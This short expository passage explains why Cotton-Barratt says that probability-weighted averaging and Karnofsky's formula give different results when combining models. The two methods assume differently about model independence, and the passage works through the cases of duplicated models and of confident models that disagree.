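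Cotton-Barratt explained that the two methods disagree because they make different assumptions. An average weighted by probability assumes that exactly one of the models is correct, while Karnofsky's simple formula assumes that each provides independent information about the same quantity. Neither assumption is quite true. A funder that adds a slightly altered copy of one model has learned almost nothing, but if the method counts the copy as a separate source, the combined estimate will shift toward it. And if two confident models give very different answers, one of them is badly wrong, so the truth probably isn't in between. Cotton-Barratt advised rechecking the assumptions when models disagree like this, before combining anything.
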